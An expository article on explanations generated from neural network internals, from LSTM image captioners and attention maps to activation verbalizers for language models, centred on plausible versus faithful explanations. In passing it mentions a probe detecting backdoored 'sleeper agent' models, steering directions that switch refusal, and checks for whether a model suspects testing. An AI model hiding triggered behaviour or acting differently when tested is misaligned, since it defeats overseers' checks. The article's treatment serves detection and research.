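# Text explanations generated from the internal states of recurrent networks and language models

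## Hidden states, generated explanations and what faithfulness means

A neural network computes with vectors, or lists of numbers. Between the input (a photograph, a paragraph) and the output (a label, the next word), it produces a long series of intermediate vectors that hold what it has computed so far. A person who prints one out sees several thousand decimals and learns nothing from them. One line of research tries to solve this problem by training a second network, sometimes a copy of the first, to take the vector as input and produce a sentence about it. Image captioning came first, with recurrent networks that from 2014 on produced captions from the vector an image network computes for a photograph. By 2026 researchers were applying the same idea to large language models, using a second language model, called a *verbalizer*, to produce text about the first model's vectors.

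Generated explanations are appealing because they are easy to read, but a network that has learned to produce fluent English from a vector will do so whether or not the English is correct. An explanation can be correct about the input, such as a photograph or paragraph, about what the vector contains, or about how the network reached its output. Testing for one kind of correctness gives little evidence of the others.

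### How a network holds its state, and how a decoder produces words

A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector along from step to step. That vector is its *hidden state*. With $x_t$ for the element at step $t$ (one word, say) and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that step,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The function $f$ is the same at every step, and training sets its parameters. In the simplest version, $f$ multiplies the old state and the new element by two matrices of learned weights, adds the results, and squeezes every number in the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The third state depends on the first word only through the second state, so anything the network retains about the start of a sentence has to fit into one vector of fixed length. Researchers studied what such vectors hold before captioning existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*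 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes how Jeffrey Elman did this in 1991. He found the few directions along which the hidden states of a small recurrent network varied most, and followed the states' path along them as the network processed each word of a sentence.

A *decoder* runs the recurrence in order to write. It receives the vector that someone wants in words, call it $v$, and at each step it also receives the word it has just produced. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016), in *Attentive Explanations*, use a decoder of this form:

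$$h_t = f(v, w_{t-1}, h_{t-1}), \qquad p(w_t) = \text{softmax}(W h_t).$$

The matrix $W$ turns the hidden state into one score for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) uses a related decoder, whose first input is a marker for the start of a sentence. The decoder draws a word from the probabilities, takes that word as its next input, and repeats these steps until it draws a marker for the end.

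The decoder has learned from many sentences which words tend to follow which. After "a bird with a long white", the word "neck" is likely almost regardless of what $v$ contains. So part of a generated sentence comes from the vector and part from the decoder's knowledge of how sentences usually go, and nothing in the text shows which part is which.

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, do not squeeze everything through one running state. They compute a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vectors at layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this:

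$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other positions in the text, or only from earlier positions if the model generates text. The MLP part, a small network of its own, then works on each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector, so the vector at layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus the contributions of twenty layers. An *activation*, written $h_{\ell,t}$ and loosely also called a "hidden state", is the vector that the network produces at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ for a given input. A model with 80 layers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 80,000 activations, so a method that puts one of them into words leaves the rest undescribed. To produce text, the transformer turns the final-layer vector at the last position into word probabilities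 as above, appends the chosen word, and repeats. A verbalizer does the same, except that at one place in its prompt it receives another model's activation instead of a word's vector.

### Description, justification and introspective explanation

Suppose an image network labels a photograph "western grebe", and a decoder produces a sentence to go with the label. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish several kinds of sentence it could produce. A *description* reports what is in the picture, such as a large bird with a white neck and a black back in the water. This is correct but would fit a Laysan albatross equally well, because a description need not relate to the label. A *justification* gives evidence for the label, for example that the bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. An *introspective explanation* is meant to report how the network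 arrived at the label. Their example is that filter 2, one of the network's internal pattern detectors, has a high activation.

Both of the last two use the word "because", so a reader can easily confuse them. Park and colleagues give a similar pair of examples about a man on skis. One can justify the label "skiing" by pointing to the snowy hill and the skis, but an introspective explanation has to point to the region of the image that the network relied on, which might be neither. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification gives the reasons a decision is good and need not aim to explain how the decision was made. Even a perfect justification can therefore leave the network's workings unexplained.

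Taking the decoder's input from inside the network does not by itself make its explanation faithful. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) notes that when systems draw on intermediate representations, nothing guarantees that the operation behind the explanation is the one that generated the decision. An introspective explanation can be false, because "introspective" describes the kind of claim the text makes, not whether the claim is true.

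### Plausible and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to distinguish between two existing terms for judging explanations. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce what people would have written, which makes its text plausible but doesn't guarantee that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, could mistake that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An unconvincing explanation would do less harm because the judge would be less likely to trust it.

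Usefulness is no substitute for faithfulness either, and they have a neat thought experiment for this. Imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. Whenever the answer is correct it highlights random content words, and whenever the answer is wrong it highlights random punctuation marks. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights, discount the silly ones, and get better at their task. Every single highlight is still false as a report of what the model relied on. (The system in the story somehow knows when the answer is wrong, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right would have the same effect on a smaller scale.)

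Researchers use "faithful" in different senses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies one source of confusion: hallucination researchers often call a text faithful when it agrees with the user's input, while reasoning researchers ask whether the stated steps match the model's internal decision process. Text generated from activations allows a third meaning, between these two.

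### Three senses of faithful

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as a pipeline $x \to h \to y$, from inputs to hidden representations to outputs. In this account, an explanation helps to answer what information in $x$ is represented in $h$, and how that information influences $y$. A sentence in an explanation can therefore be true of the input $x$, the activation $h$, or the computation that leads from $h$ to $y$.

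An invented example shows how they can differ. A language model labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It receives "The soup was cold and we waited an hour. Two stars." and outputs "negative". A verbalizer takes the last token's activation from a middle layer and produces "The soup was cold, and that is why the review is negative." Suppose also that, without anyone knowing it, the model responds only to the number of stars.

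An explanation can be true of the input, which anyone can check here by reading the review. The sentence passes because the soup was cold, and cold soup is a fair reason to call a review negative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of check at scale. A language model splits each generated explanation into claims and labels each claim as supported by the source text, contradicted by it, or unsupported. The paper states that the scores measure support in the source, not how well a claim describes the model's internal computation.

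An explanation is true of the activation if the vector itself holds the information the explanation states, in this case that the soup was cold. The activation at the last token may well hold it, since attention can carry the complaint forward, and we will assume that it does. But the model computes the activation at the word "soup" only from the words up to that point, and "cold" comes later. If a verbalizer produces the same sentence from that earlier activation, it has guessed. The sentence is correct about the review, but it cannot be a report of what the activation contains.

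The reverse mismatch is also possible. If the model has mistaken the restaurant for a hotel, "this is a hotel review" is false of the input but true of the activation. A check against the source text would count it as an error, although it is probably the most interesting explanation the verbalizer could have produced. So although each sense of faithfulness is harder to establish than the last, an explanation can fail an easier one and still pass a harder one.

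*True of the computation.* The sentence fails in this sense because the word "why" makes it a claim about what caused the output. The model still outputs "negative" when "cold" becomes "hot" and "an hour" becomes "a minute", but it outputs "positive" when "Two stars" becomes "Five stars". The review mentioned the soup and the activation encoded it, but no later step used that information. Barez and colleagues mention this possibility, that information can remain from earlier processing without any later step reading it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses "faithfulness" in this sense, requiring that the role an explanation attributes to a state be the role the state plays in producing the output.

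Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on the model Claude Haiku 3.5 as a real case where a claim of this kind passed. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had nothing to do with the answer, the swap should not have produced California's capital. Šekrst and Geld caution that the features belong to a replacement model, a more legible stand-in built to imitate the original, and that only the effect on the answer comes from the original model. They also stress how much human effort this took for a single prompt, which is a large part of why researchers want generated text instead.

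### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can evaluate an image caption by comparing it with sentences that people wrote after looking at the photograph, but nobody can write such sentences for an activation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They argue that, for similar reasons, nobody can supply labelled examples to learn from.

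Researchers can record every activation in a model and rerun the computation as often as they like, which in one way leaves them much better off than psychologists. Šekrst and Geld cite the choice-blindness experiments of Petter Johansson and colleagues, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters covertly swapped the photographs. Many participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The experimenters could detect this because they had an independent record of the choice. Researchers studying a network have a complete record of its activations, but no agreed translation of them into English against which to check a generated explanation. Some activations may have no good translation, since Barez and colleagues allow that networks use concepts for which people have no words.

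Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, find that their generated texts sometimes make false claims about the input, which they can check against the input itself. They write that no ground truth is available for the claim that a model suspects it is being tested, because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. They check this claim indirectly by making the inputs look more or less like a test and seeing whether the generated texts shift accordingly. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* uses "plausible" instead of "true" for similar reasons, because "true" could suggest accuracy about the underlying computation, for which there is no ground truth.

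Researchers are left with proxies for faithfulness, such as *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the model does when its input changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such proxies rest on different assumptions, so conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that existing tests of model-written explanations look only at outputs and therefore measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and somebody will always find an input where it fails. They suggest asking instead how faithful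 an explanation is, for which model and on what kind of input.

### Probes and steering

Two tools give partial evidence without an answer key. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts one property from an activation. In its usual, linear form it computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. To probe for cold food in the invented example, one would collect activations from a few thousand reviews, label each review by whether it complains of cold food, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the held-out reviews is evidence that the activation carries the information, and so bears on whether a sentence is true of the activation.

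A probe can mislead, though. It may be detecting something that merely goes along with cold food, such as the word "waited". A large, flexible probe may compute the property from other information in the vector. A common safeguard, as Barez and colleagues describe it, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Even if the probe passes this test, the model may not use the information. For some purposes that hardly matters. Barez and colleagues cite a probe by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues that works as an alarm for "sleeper agents" without explaining the mechanism. Sleeper agents are models with a hidden dangerous behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random triggered input above a random ordinary one, was over 99%, although its training data contained neither the trigger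 nor the behaviour.

*Steering* intervenes. The experimenter adds a vector $v$ to an activation while the model is running, scaled by a strength $\alpha$,

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

and watches what happens to the output. A popular way to get $v$ is to average the activations for two contrasting sets of inputs and subtract one average from the other. Researchers have found directions in this way that make a model refuse requests or comply with them. Because steering changes an internal state and then looks at behaviour, it bears on claims about the computation, which a probe alone cannot reach. For the restaurant model one would expect a push along a "five stars" direction to flip the label and a push along a "hot soup" direction to do nothing.

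The hard part is finding a direction that represents only the star rating. Five-star and two-star reviews also differ on average in tone and in what they say about the food and service, so the difference between their average vectors includes all of these features. Pairs of reviews that are identical except for the rating would isolate it better. Barez and colleagues add that a steering vector can act on several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use. A null result is also only weak evidence that the model does not use a direction, because a transformer often stores the same information in more than one place. If steering along a direction does change the label, this shows that the model responds to that direction at that strength, but not that the direction determined the label of this particular review without steering.

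## Image captions from recurrent networks, 2014 to 2018

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) based its captioner on machine translation. Translation systems of the time used one recurrent network to turn a sentence into a vector and a second to write the translation from that vector. *Show and Tell* replaced the first with a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small pattern detectors across it, and kept the second to write the English caption.

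### From one vector to a sentence

Vinyals and colleagues used a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs. They took the vector from its last hidden layer and trained only the top layer further, so that the image vector was in the same 512-dimensional space as the word vectors.

A simple recurrent network overwrites its whole hidden state at every step, and the training signal tends to fade or blow up on its way back through many such steps. *Show and Tell* therefore uses a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM carries a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$, and controls it with three gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another list, position by position. With $x_t$ for the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ for the hidden state,

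$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_{ix}x_t + W_{ih}h_{t-1}) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fh}h_{t-1}) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_{ox}x_t + W_{oh}h_{t-1}) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_{cx}x_t + W_{ch}h_{t-1}) \\
h_t &= o_t \odot c_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors position by position, and training sets all the matrices $W$. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory to keep, where a 1 keeps a number and a 0 erases it. The input gate $i_t$ controls how much new material enters the memory, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory reaches the hidden state.

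To write a caption, the LSTM takes the image vector as its first input and the start marker as its second. It then runs the usual decoder loop, with a softmax over the vocabulary at every step. Always choosing the most likely next word can produce a poor sentence, so Vinyals and colleagues used beam search, keeping the 20 most likely partial sentences at every step and extending all of them.

The LSTM receives the image only once. Vinyals and colleagues found that supplying it at every step produced worse captions, because the network overfitted to noise in the training images. By the eighth word, any information the LSTM retains about the image is in $h_t$ and $c_t$, mixed with information about the first seven words.

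Each training example is a photograph $I$ with a caption $S_1, \ldots, S_N$ that a person wrote. Training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as large as possible over all the examples:

$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \ldots, S_{t-1}),$$

where $S_0$ is the start marker. At every step the LSTM receives the person's earlier words instead of its own, and the sum grows when it puts more probability on the word the person wrote next. The sum grows just as much if the extra probability comes from the earlier words as if it comes from the photograph. (The captioners that researchers trained from 2016 on to justify a classification started from the same objective.)

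### Attention over regions

One vector for a whole photograph loses detail. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, took their vectors from an earlier layer of the convolutional network, where the numbers still have a spatial layout. This gave them a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 numbers at each, or 196 region vectors $a_1, \ldots, a_{196}$. Before each word, a small network $f_{\text{att}}$ computes a score for every region from the region's vector and the previous hidden state, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

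$$e_{ti} = f_{\text{att}}(a_i, h_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{tk})}.$$

In *soft attention*, the weighted average of the region vectors, $z_t = \sum_i \alpha_{ti} a_i$, becomes the *context vector* for this step. The LSTM receives it together with the previous word and computes $h_t$. The word probabilities then depend on the previous word's vector $E y_{t-1}$, the hidden state and the context vector:

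$$p(y_t) \propto \exp\big(L_o(E y_{t-1} + L_h h_t + L_z z_t)\big),$$

with learned matrices $L_o$, $L_h$ and $L_z$. Because $h_{t-1}$ reflects the words so far, the weights move around the photograph as the sentence grows.

*Hard attention* treats the weights as probabilities and draws a single region, whose vector becomes $z_t$. Ordinary training relies on calculating how a small change in a parameter changes the result, which can't be done through a random draw. Xu and colleagues therefore used a form of reinforcement learning. The network samples a series of regions, and training favours those regions more strongly the more probable they make the human caption.

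### One decoding step in numbers

Suppose a photograph shows a dog leaping for a frisbee on a lawn, and the caption so far is "a dog catching a". All the numbers here are invented. There are three regions with two numbers each: the dog $a_1 = (3, 0)$, the frisbee $a_2 = (0, 3)$ and the lawn $a_3 = (1, 1)$. The network $f_{\text{att}}$ gives them scores of 1, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The context vector is

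$$z = 0.24\,(3,0) + 0.67\,(0,3) + 0.09\,(1,1) = (0.81,\ 2.10).$$

The vocabulary has four words. Each word's score is the sum of a part from the earlier words and a part from the context vector $z$. For "frisbee", the context part is the second number of $z$; for "ball", it is half that number; for "dog", it is the first number; and for "stick", it is zero. In the real network the two parts are not fully separate, because $h_t$ already contains some of $z_t$.

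| Word | From the earlier words | From the context vector | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frisbee | 1.0 | 2.10 | 3.10 | 0.68 |
| ball | 1.0 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 0.24 |
| stick | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| dog | −1.0 | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.03 |

The LSTM outputs "frisbee". If the human caption also has "frisbee" here, this step adds about −0.4 to the training sum. If it has "ball", the step adds about −1.4. Hard attention would sample the frisbee 67% of the time and the dog 24% of the time. If it sampled the dog, $z$ would be $(3, 0)$ and the most likely word would be "dog", at 51%.

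Suppose the training captions described dogs catching frisbees so often that the earlier words alone gave "frisbee" a score of 4 instead of 1. The word would then have a probability of 92% even without the context vector. But the attention weights would be the same, and a picture of them would still show a bright spot on the frisbee.

### What a caption score measures

BLEU-4, the usual score at the time, measures what share of the one- to four-word runs in a generated caption also occur in captions that people wrote for the same photograph. The system built by Vinyals and colleagues scored 27.7 on COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. Human captions, which they scored against the other people's captions, got 21.7. But when they asked people to rate captions from 1 to 4 on Flickr8k, a smaller collection, the generated captions averaged 2.37 and the human ones 3.89.

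The captioner probably produces the most typical phrasing, which overlaps with what other people wrote. Vinyals and colleagues found that its top choice for a photograph was a sentence from the training captions 80% of the time. In a follow-up with the same main title, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) report that the system shared first place in the 2015 COCO captioning challenge with a team from Microsoft Research.

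Attention brought little improvement in BLEU-4 scores. On COCO, Xu and colleagues report 24.3 for soft attention and 25.0 for hard, compared with 24.6 for the *Show and Tell* captioner, though that figure came from several networks combined and a different split of the photographs. On Flickr30k, soft attention scored 19.1 and hard attention 19.9, compared with 18.3 for *Show and Tell*. The gain was clearer on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human captions, where soft attention scored 23.9 on COCO and the best earlier system in their comparison scored 20.7.

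These scores compare the generated caption with the human ones, without using the photograph or the vector the encoder made from it. *Explain and Improve* (Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) shows a case where this matters. The paper's captioner wrote that a man was holding a banana when he was holding a yellow frisbee, and the analysis traced the word "banana" to the frisbee's pixels. The word was wrong about the photograph but may well have described the activation accurately, and a caption score counts it as a mistake. If the encoder had missed the frisbee and the LSTM had guessed "frisbee" from the words "man" and "park", the score would have been higher.

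### Objects that are not in the picture

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) checked captions against the photographs. For a photograph of a woman on the phone, one captioning model wrote that she was sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. Another model's caption was correct and didn't mention a bench. The incorrect caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with human captions, while the correct one scored 0.54.

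Their own measure, CHAIR, comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of mentioned objects that are absent from the image}}{\text{number of objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{number of captions}}$$

CHAIR covers the 80 types of object that annotators outlined in COCO and uses a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if an annotator outlined it or a human caption mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because people leave objects out of captions, and the annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables. CHAIR resembles the way Lek and colleagues later checked claims about activations against the source text, but it covers only nouns.

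On the standard COCO test photographs, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named something that was not there. Rohrbach and colleagues compared ordinary training, with the objective given above, with a second round of training that rewarded the CIDEr score directly:

| Captioner | Attention | CIDEr, ordinary training | Captions with an absent object | CIDEr, after training on CIDEr | Captions with an absent object |
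|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | no | 90.8 | 17.7% | 93.0 | 17.7% |
| FC | no | 95.8 | 15.4% | 103.9 | 14.4% |
| Att2In | yes | 102.0 | 10.8% | 106.7 | 12.2% |
| TopDown | yes | 107.6 | 8.4% | 117.2 | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | yes | 113.7 | 8.3% | 120.6 | 10.4% |

Under ordinary training, captioners with better scores also hallucinated less. Training captioners to maximize the score always improved it, but also increased hallucination in all three that used attention. TopDown's hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 13.6% while its CIDEr score improved by almost ten points, so a developer who went by the score alone would have chosen the version that hallucinated more.

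Rohrbach and colleagues then asked whether the false objects came from the photograph or from habits of language. They trained one model to predict objects from the photograph alone and another to predict the next word from the earlier words alone, then checked which would have made the captioner's mistakes. For a plate of food, a captioner wrote "broccoli and a fork", although there was no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's first guess for the last word was "fork". They repeated the comparison on versions of TopDown with parts removed. In the versions that hallucinated more, the mistakes were more consistent with the language model and less consistent with the image model. As one captioner trained, its mistakes became less like the language model's and more like the image model's, which suggests that it learned to write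 fluently before it learned to use the photograph.

For almost every captioner, the most common false object was a dining table, often after "sitting" or "on top of". False objects appeared on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption, when the captioner had plenty of earlier words to predict from.

This is good evidence that language habits play a large part, but it rests on resemblance. Forks appear with plates in both photographs and sentences, so a captioner could learn the association from either. Rohrbach and colleagues themselves found that a cat in the photograph often went with a laptop that appeared only in the caption. Telling the two sources apart requires removing part of the photograph or some of the earlier words and checking whether the captioner still produces the false word.

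### Gender words chosen from context

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) studied gender words in captions, which were often correct for a bad reason. They fine-tuned the *Show and Tell* captioner on COCO photographs of men and women, with about three photographs of men for every one of a woman. The captioner wrote the wrong gender for 34% of the women and 4% of the men, and used a neutral word such as "person" for about a fifth of each group.

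Some of this comes from the captioner's tendency to use the more common word, but objects in the scene also affected the choice. Among captions that mention a person and a motorcycle, 40% of the human ones had a male word, compared with 81% of the captioner's. For umbrellas, the share with a female word was 40% in human captions and 64% in the captioner's.

Burns and colleagues tested which parts of a photograph a gender word depended on by dividing the photograph into a 10 by 10 grid, blanking out one square at a time and measuring how far the probability of "man" or "woman" fell. The most important point lay on the person in 42.8% of cases, about twice the 21.3% expected for a random point. In the other cases, the captioner may still have used several parts of the person that each counted for less, which this test would miss.

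Their remedy, Equalizer, also trains on copies of the photographs in which the person's outline is filled with an average colour. One new term in the objective penalises any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman" on these copies, and another rewards a clearly higher probability for one of the words when the person is visible. The share of women described with a wrong gender word fell to 13%, and the most important point in the image lay on the person more often. The share of men described with a correct male word also fell, from 75% to 59%, mostly because the captioner used more neutral words. Burns and colleagues note that the rest of the caption usually stayed the same.

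In the terms of the restaurant example, "a man on a snowboard" is true of the input whenever the snowboarder is a man, even if the network produced the word "man" because of the snowboard. The caption doesn't describe how the network produced it, so it isn't an unfaithful explanation. But the word "man" isn't reliable evidence that the network detected a man.

### Whether an attention map shows the reason for a word

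*Show, Attend and Tell* seemed to offer a way to check this, because the model's attention weights for each word can be drawn as a bright patch over the photograph. Xu and colleagues published many of these maps, including some for wrong captions, and wrote that the maps agreed very strongly with human intuition. They supported this claim with example pictures but did not measure the agreement.

*Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2016) measured how much of a captioner's attention fell on the objects being described. People had drawn boxes around the things that phrases in the Flickr30k captions refer to, and the paper added up the attention weight inside the right box. When the captioner was made to write the human captions, 38% of the weight fell inside, compared with 32% if the weight had been spread evenly over the photograph. For phrases in the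 captioner's own captions that also appeared in human ones, the figures were 52% and 40%. For small objects they were 25% and 12%, a more impressive result because a large object receives a lot of attention by chance. Training the weights directly on the boxes raised these scores and slightly improved the captions.

A box drawn by a person shows where that person would look, so comparing an attention map with it tests whether the map is plausible. In the frisbee example, the map puts 0.67 of its weight on the frisbee and gets the same score whether the word depends on the context vector or the model would have produced it anyway. Agreement with people can also arise before the model generates a caption. *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (2019) compared the regions people looked at while captioning with the activations of a convolutional encoder and found over 70% agreement, though it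 picked the best match for each region from 512 activation maps.

Rohrbach and colleagues instead trained a version of TopDown without attention, which took a plain average over the image regions. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 10.8% to 14.2%, and to 25.7% when they also removed the spatial layout of the image features. They concluded that much of the benefit of attention models came from having the layout, and less from choosing among regions. Because they trained each version separately, we can't infer from these results what attention did for a particular word in the original captioner.

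Sun and colleagues came closest to testing why a captioner chose a word. They compared attention maps with other methods, including *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which works backwards from a word's score and divides it among the pixels and the earlier words, giving positive shares to those that support the word and negative shares to those that oppose it. For each method, they covered the 20 patches of the photograph that it ranked highest and had the model caption the photograph again. Across 9,645 object words, covering the patches ranked highest by relevance propagation or the other fine-grained methods removed the word from the caption more often than covering those ranked highest by attention. Attention maps are coarse, which may account for part of the difference. Sun and colleagues also deleted the three earlier words that relevance propagation ranked highest, and the probability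 of the next word fell further than after random deletions. Attention maps can't show the influence of earlier words because they cover only the photograph.

Relevance propagation, the better method, was still poor at detecting hallucinations. For many false objects, it assigned mostly negative relevance to the pixels, as one would expect if the word came from the earlier words in the caption. But when Sun and colleagues used these scores to separate true object words from false ones, the AUROC was only 0.60, compared with 0.56 for the best result from attention maps and 0.5 for guessing.

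An attention map accurately records the weights used to average the region vectors, but not how much that average changed the generated word. It also shows only roughly which pixels mattered. Xu and colleagues point out that the image areas behind neighbouring region vectors overlap heavily, so the vector "at" the frisbee also carries information about the dog.

### After recurrent captioners

Transformer-based captioners had begun to replace recurrent ones by 2020, when Sun and colleagues listed several of the newer models. In today's vision-language models, a large language model receives the vectors from an image encoder along with the words of a prompt. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) found that models with more parameters or higher caption scores did not necessarily mention fewer objects missing from the image, as measured by CHAIR.

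CHAIR is still in use. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, describes it alongside POPE, which tests a model with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image, and notes that no single measure has become standard. In *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (2026), the open model LLaVA-1.5 named an absent object in 51.3% of its captions for 500 COCO photographs, and 16.8% of the objects it mentioned were absent. The figures for InstructBLIP were 51.0% and 24.2%. Both models date from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

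Higher error rates per caption don't show that captioning got several times worse after 2018, because researchers now ask for much longer captions. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) prompts models to describe each image in detail and lets them write up to 140 tokens, where the older captions had about nine words. At an error rate of 16.8% per object, about half of captions that mention four objects would include a false one, if the errors are independent. The rate per object is the fairer comparison with the 5% to 13% that Rohrbach and colleagues found, though it is still imperfect because a long description also has to cover smaller and less obvious things.

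CHAIR itself makes mistakes, and they are more likely in longer text. As *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, it counts "people" as a hallucination if a caption says an empty park would be a great place for people. It misses an invented second person if the picture already shows one person, and it confuses the colour orange with the fruit.

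Language habits are still a suspected cause of models mentioning objects that aren't in the image. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) examined descriptions of 5,000 COCO photographs by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, and measured how strongly each word depended on the image. On average, words for absent objects depended on it significantly less than words for present ones, which the paper attributes to over-reliance on language. An average can't show where any particular word came from, and some of the false objects are surely visual errors.

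## Captioning networks that justify a decision, 2016 to 2018

In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues built a captioner meant to give reasons for a classifier's decision about the species of a bird in a photograph. Like earlier captioners, it was an LSTM that learned from human descriptions, but it also received the classifier's decision as input. Because an ordinary caption fits dozens of species, they trained it with a reward for sentences that identify the species.

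### From a description to a justification

The classifier is a convolutional network that distinguishes 200 species of North American birds with 84% accuracy. For each photograph, the captioner receives the 8,192 numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer and a vector for the predicted species. Hendricks and colleagues made the species vectors from text by training an LSTM to write sentences about the training photographs and averaging its hidden states for each species. Each vector is therefore a rough summary of what people write about that species.

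The collection has 11,788 photographs, each with five sentences written by people. They described the birds without being asked why each bird belonged to its species. One part of the training objective, the *relevance loss*, is the usual captioning objective conditioned on the species $C$ as well as the photograph $I$.

The other part is the *discriminative reward*. Hendricks and colleagues trained a separate LSTM to name the species from a sentence alone, then froze it. It was right for 22% of human sentences it had not been trained on, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. During training the captioner samples a sentence $\tilde{w}$ of its own, and the reward is the probability that this sentence classifier gives to the correct species:

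$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w}).$$

For a batch of $N$ photographs, training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_{0:t}, I, C) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w} \sim p(w \mid I, C)}\big[R_D(\tilde{w})\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. (The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, but a loss to be minimised needs one.)

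Sampling a sentence is a random draw, which blocks ordinary training just as it did in hard attention. Hendricks and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which gives

$$\nabla_W\, \mathbb{E}\big[R_D(\tilde{w})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_D(\tilde{w})\, \nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w})\big].$$

The right-hand side is easy to estimate. The captioner samples a sentence, and the training procedure calculates the change to the weights $W$ that would make that sentence more probable, then multiplies that change by the reward.

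### Why a generic sentence earns less

Suppose a photograph shows a cardinal with its crest and black face in plain view, and there are only four red species to choose from. The sentence classifier gives these invented probabilities:

| Sentence | Cardinal | Summer tanager | Scarlet tanager | Vermilion flycatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this is a small red bird" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| "this is a red bird with a crest and a black face" | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

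Both sentences are true, but the generic one earns 0.30 and the specific one 0.90.

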